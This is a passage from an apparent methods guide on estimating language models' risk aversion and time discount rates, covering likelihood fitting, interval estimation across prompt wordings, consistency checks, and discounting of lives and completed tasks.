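ln[P(lottery)/P(sure)] = [ln CE − ln s]/μ₁ + a₁z

ln[P(later)/P(sooner)] = [ln PV − ln x₁]/μ₂ + a₂z

CE is the lottery's certainty equivalent, which depends on r and ω. PV is the immediate sum worth as much as the later payment, and it depends on r, ω and δ. The variable z is 1 when the lottery or the later payment comes first and −1 when it comes second, so a₁ and a₂ measure position bias. The researcher sets ω to the same value in both equations and estimates the other parameters by maximizing the joint likelihood of all the answers, as in studies of human subjects. If she can read the token probabilities, she can fit the two equations to the log odds directly.

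When ω = 0, PV is x₂/(1 + m)^t, where t is the delay in years, so the researcher can estimate m and r separately and combine them as in the two-question case.

A program that fits these equations should first run on simulated choices, to check that it recovers the parameters that generated them. It should also start its search from several points. Wang and colleagues warn that the likelihood of such utility models often has more than one peak. This is one reason they used Bayesian methods, which also produce an interval for each parameter.

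The interval for δ has to include the uncertainty about r. Suppose the estimate of r is 0.5 with a standard error of 0.05, and the continuous money discount rate is 19.1 percent with a standard error of one percentage point. If the researcher treats r as known, the 95 percent interval for δ runs from 8.9 to 11.1 percent. If she includes the error in r and assumes the two errors are independent, the interval runs from 7.7 to 12.3 percent, about twice as wide.

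Even this interval is too narrow if every answer came from one prompt. Thousands of samples can make the sampling error negligible, but they don't show how the answers would change if the prompt said "receive" instead of "get". The researcher should write several versions of each task and compute the interval by repeatedly resampling whole versions with replacement and refitting the choice model each time. This treats the wordings, rather than the individual samples, as the independent observations.

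### When not to estimate a rate

Before fitting anything, the researcher should check that the model's choices respond to the amounts and delays in the right direction. The share of "later" answers should rise with the later amount and fall with the delay, and the share of lottery choices should fall as the sure amount rises. Ross and colleagues included a check of this kind in their competence test for discounting, and also checked whether the model preferred some money to none. Fish and colleagues argue that such checks test reliability more than competence. They tested competence by telling models what interest rate to apply. For lotteries, a researcher could test it by telling the model that the user cares only about the average payout and checking whether it chooses the option with the higher average.

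Consistent answers are necessary for a trustworthy estimate, but they are not sufficient. On the questionnaire that Rios-Sialer and colleagues used, models without a persona were 89 to 93 percent consistent, close to the 96 percent of the human control group. Yet for both Qwen models, the search for switch points gave a very different discount rate than the questionnaire did.

If the amounts have no clear effect on the answers, as with GPT-3.5 in Goli and Singh's experiment, there is no discount rate to estimate. The calculation would divide by an effect close to zero, so a tiny sampling error could change the result from a huge positive rate to a negative one. The researcher should report that the model did not trade time against money.

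The same applies if the model chooses the first option throughout the price list, or if its two orderings give very different switch points.

A model that merely calculates is harder to recognise. Kim and colleagues asked GPT-5 to recommend investments to customers. When it had no record of a customer's past choices, it recommended whatever had the highest expected return. A good fit to linear utility can't reveal that a model is only averaging payouts or compounding interest.

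A researcher can test whether the model is comparing the offer with a savings account by mentioning an account in the prompt and varying its interest rate. If the implied discount rate is about 2 percent when the account pays 2 percent and about 8 percent when it pays 8, the model is making that comparison, and the researcher should report only a money discount rate.

A fitted curve that predicts new choices little better than guessing is another reason to stop. An r that changes greatly between lotteries with similar prizes is also a reason, because the researcher would then have no single value to use in the correction.

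### Lives, tasks and other outcomes

Researchers may also want to know how a model discounts outcomes other than money. Suppose it is indifferent between saving 100 people now and 200 people in 20 years. If each life counts equally, the discount rate is 3.5 percent a year. If utility is concave in the number of lives, with r = 0.5, the rate is 1.7 percent.

The researcher can't estimate this r from questions about dollars. Buchanan and Foster point to evidence that people's attitudes to risk differ across domains, and a model that is risk averse about a user's savings may be risk neutral about lives. The lottery therefore has to be in lives too. If the model is indifferent between saving 50 people for certain and an even chance of saving 100 or none, r is 0 and the 3.5 percent needs no correction. If it is indifferent between that same gamble and saving 25 for certain, r is 0.5.

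When the rewards are lives saved, the counterpart to background consumption is the number of people already being saved. If the prompt describes a programme that already saves 10,000 people a year, utility may be nearly linear over another 100 or 200.

A smooth power curve may be the wrong shape for completed tasks, because five finished parts of a ten-part project could be worth almost nothing or nearly as much as all ten. The researcher can avoid choosing a curve by measuring utility only at the quantities used in the question about sooner and later rewards. Suppose a model is indifferent between five completed tasks for certain and a gamble with an 80 percent chance of ten and a 20 percent chance of none. If completing none has a utility of zero, five tasks have 80 percent of the utility of ten. If the model is also indifferent between five tasks today and ten in a year, the discount factor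 is 0.8 and the annual utility discount rate is 25 percent. Assuming that each task adds the same utility would give a rate of 100 percent.

This method would also give a biased discount rate if the model weighted probabilities unevenly or simply multiplied the number of tasks or lives by the probability. In the second case, the model would treat five tasks for certain as equal to a 50 percent chance of ten, and the calculation would give the same 100 percent discount rate as assuming linear utility.
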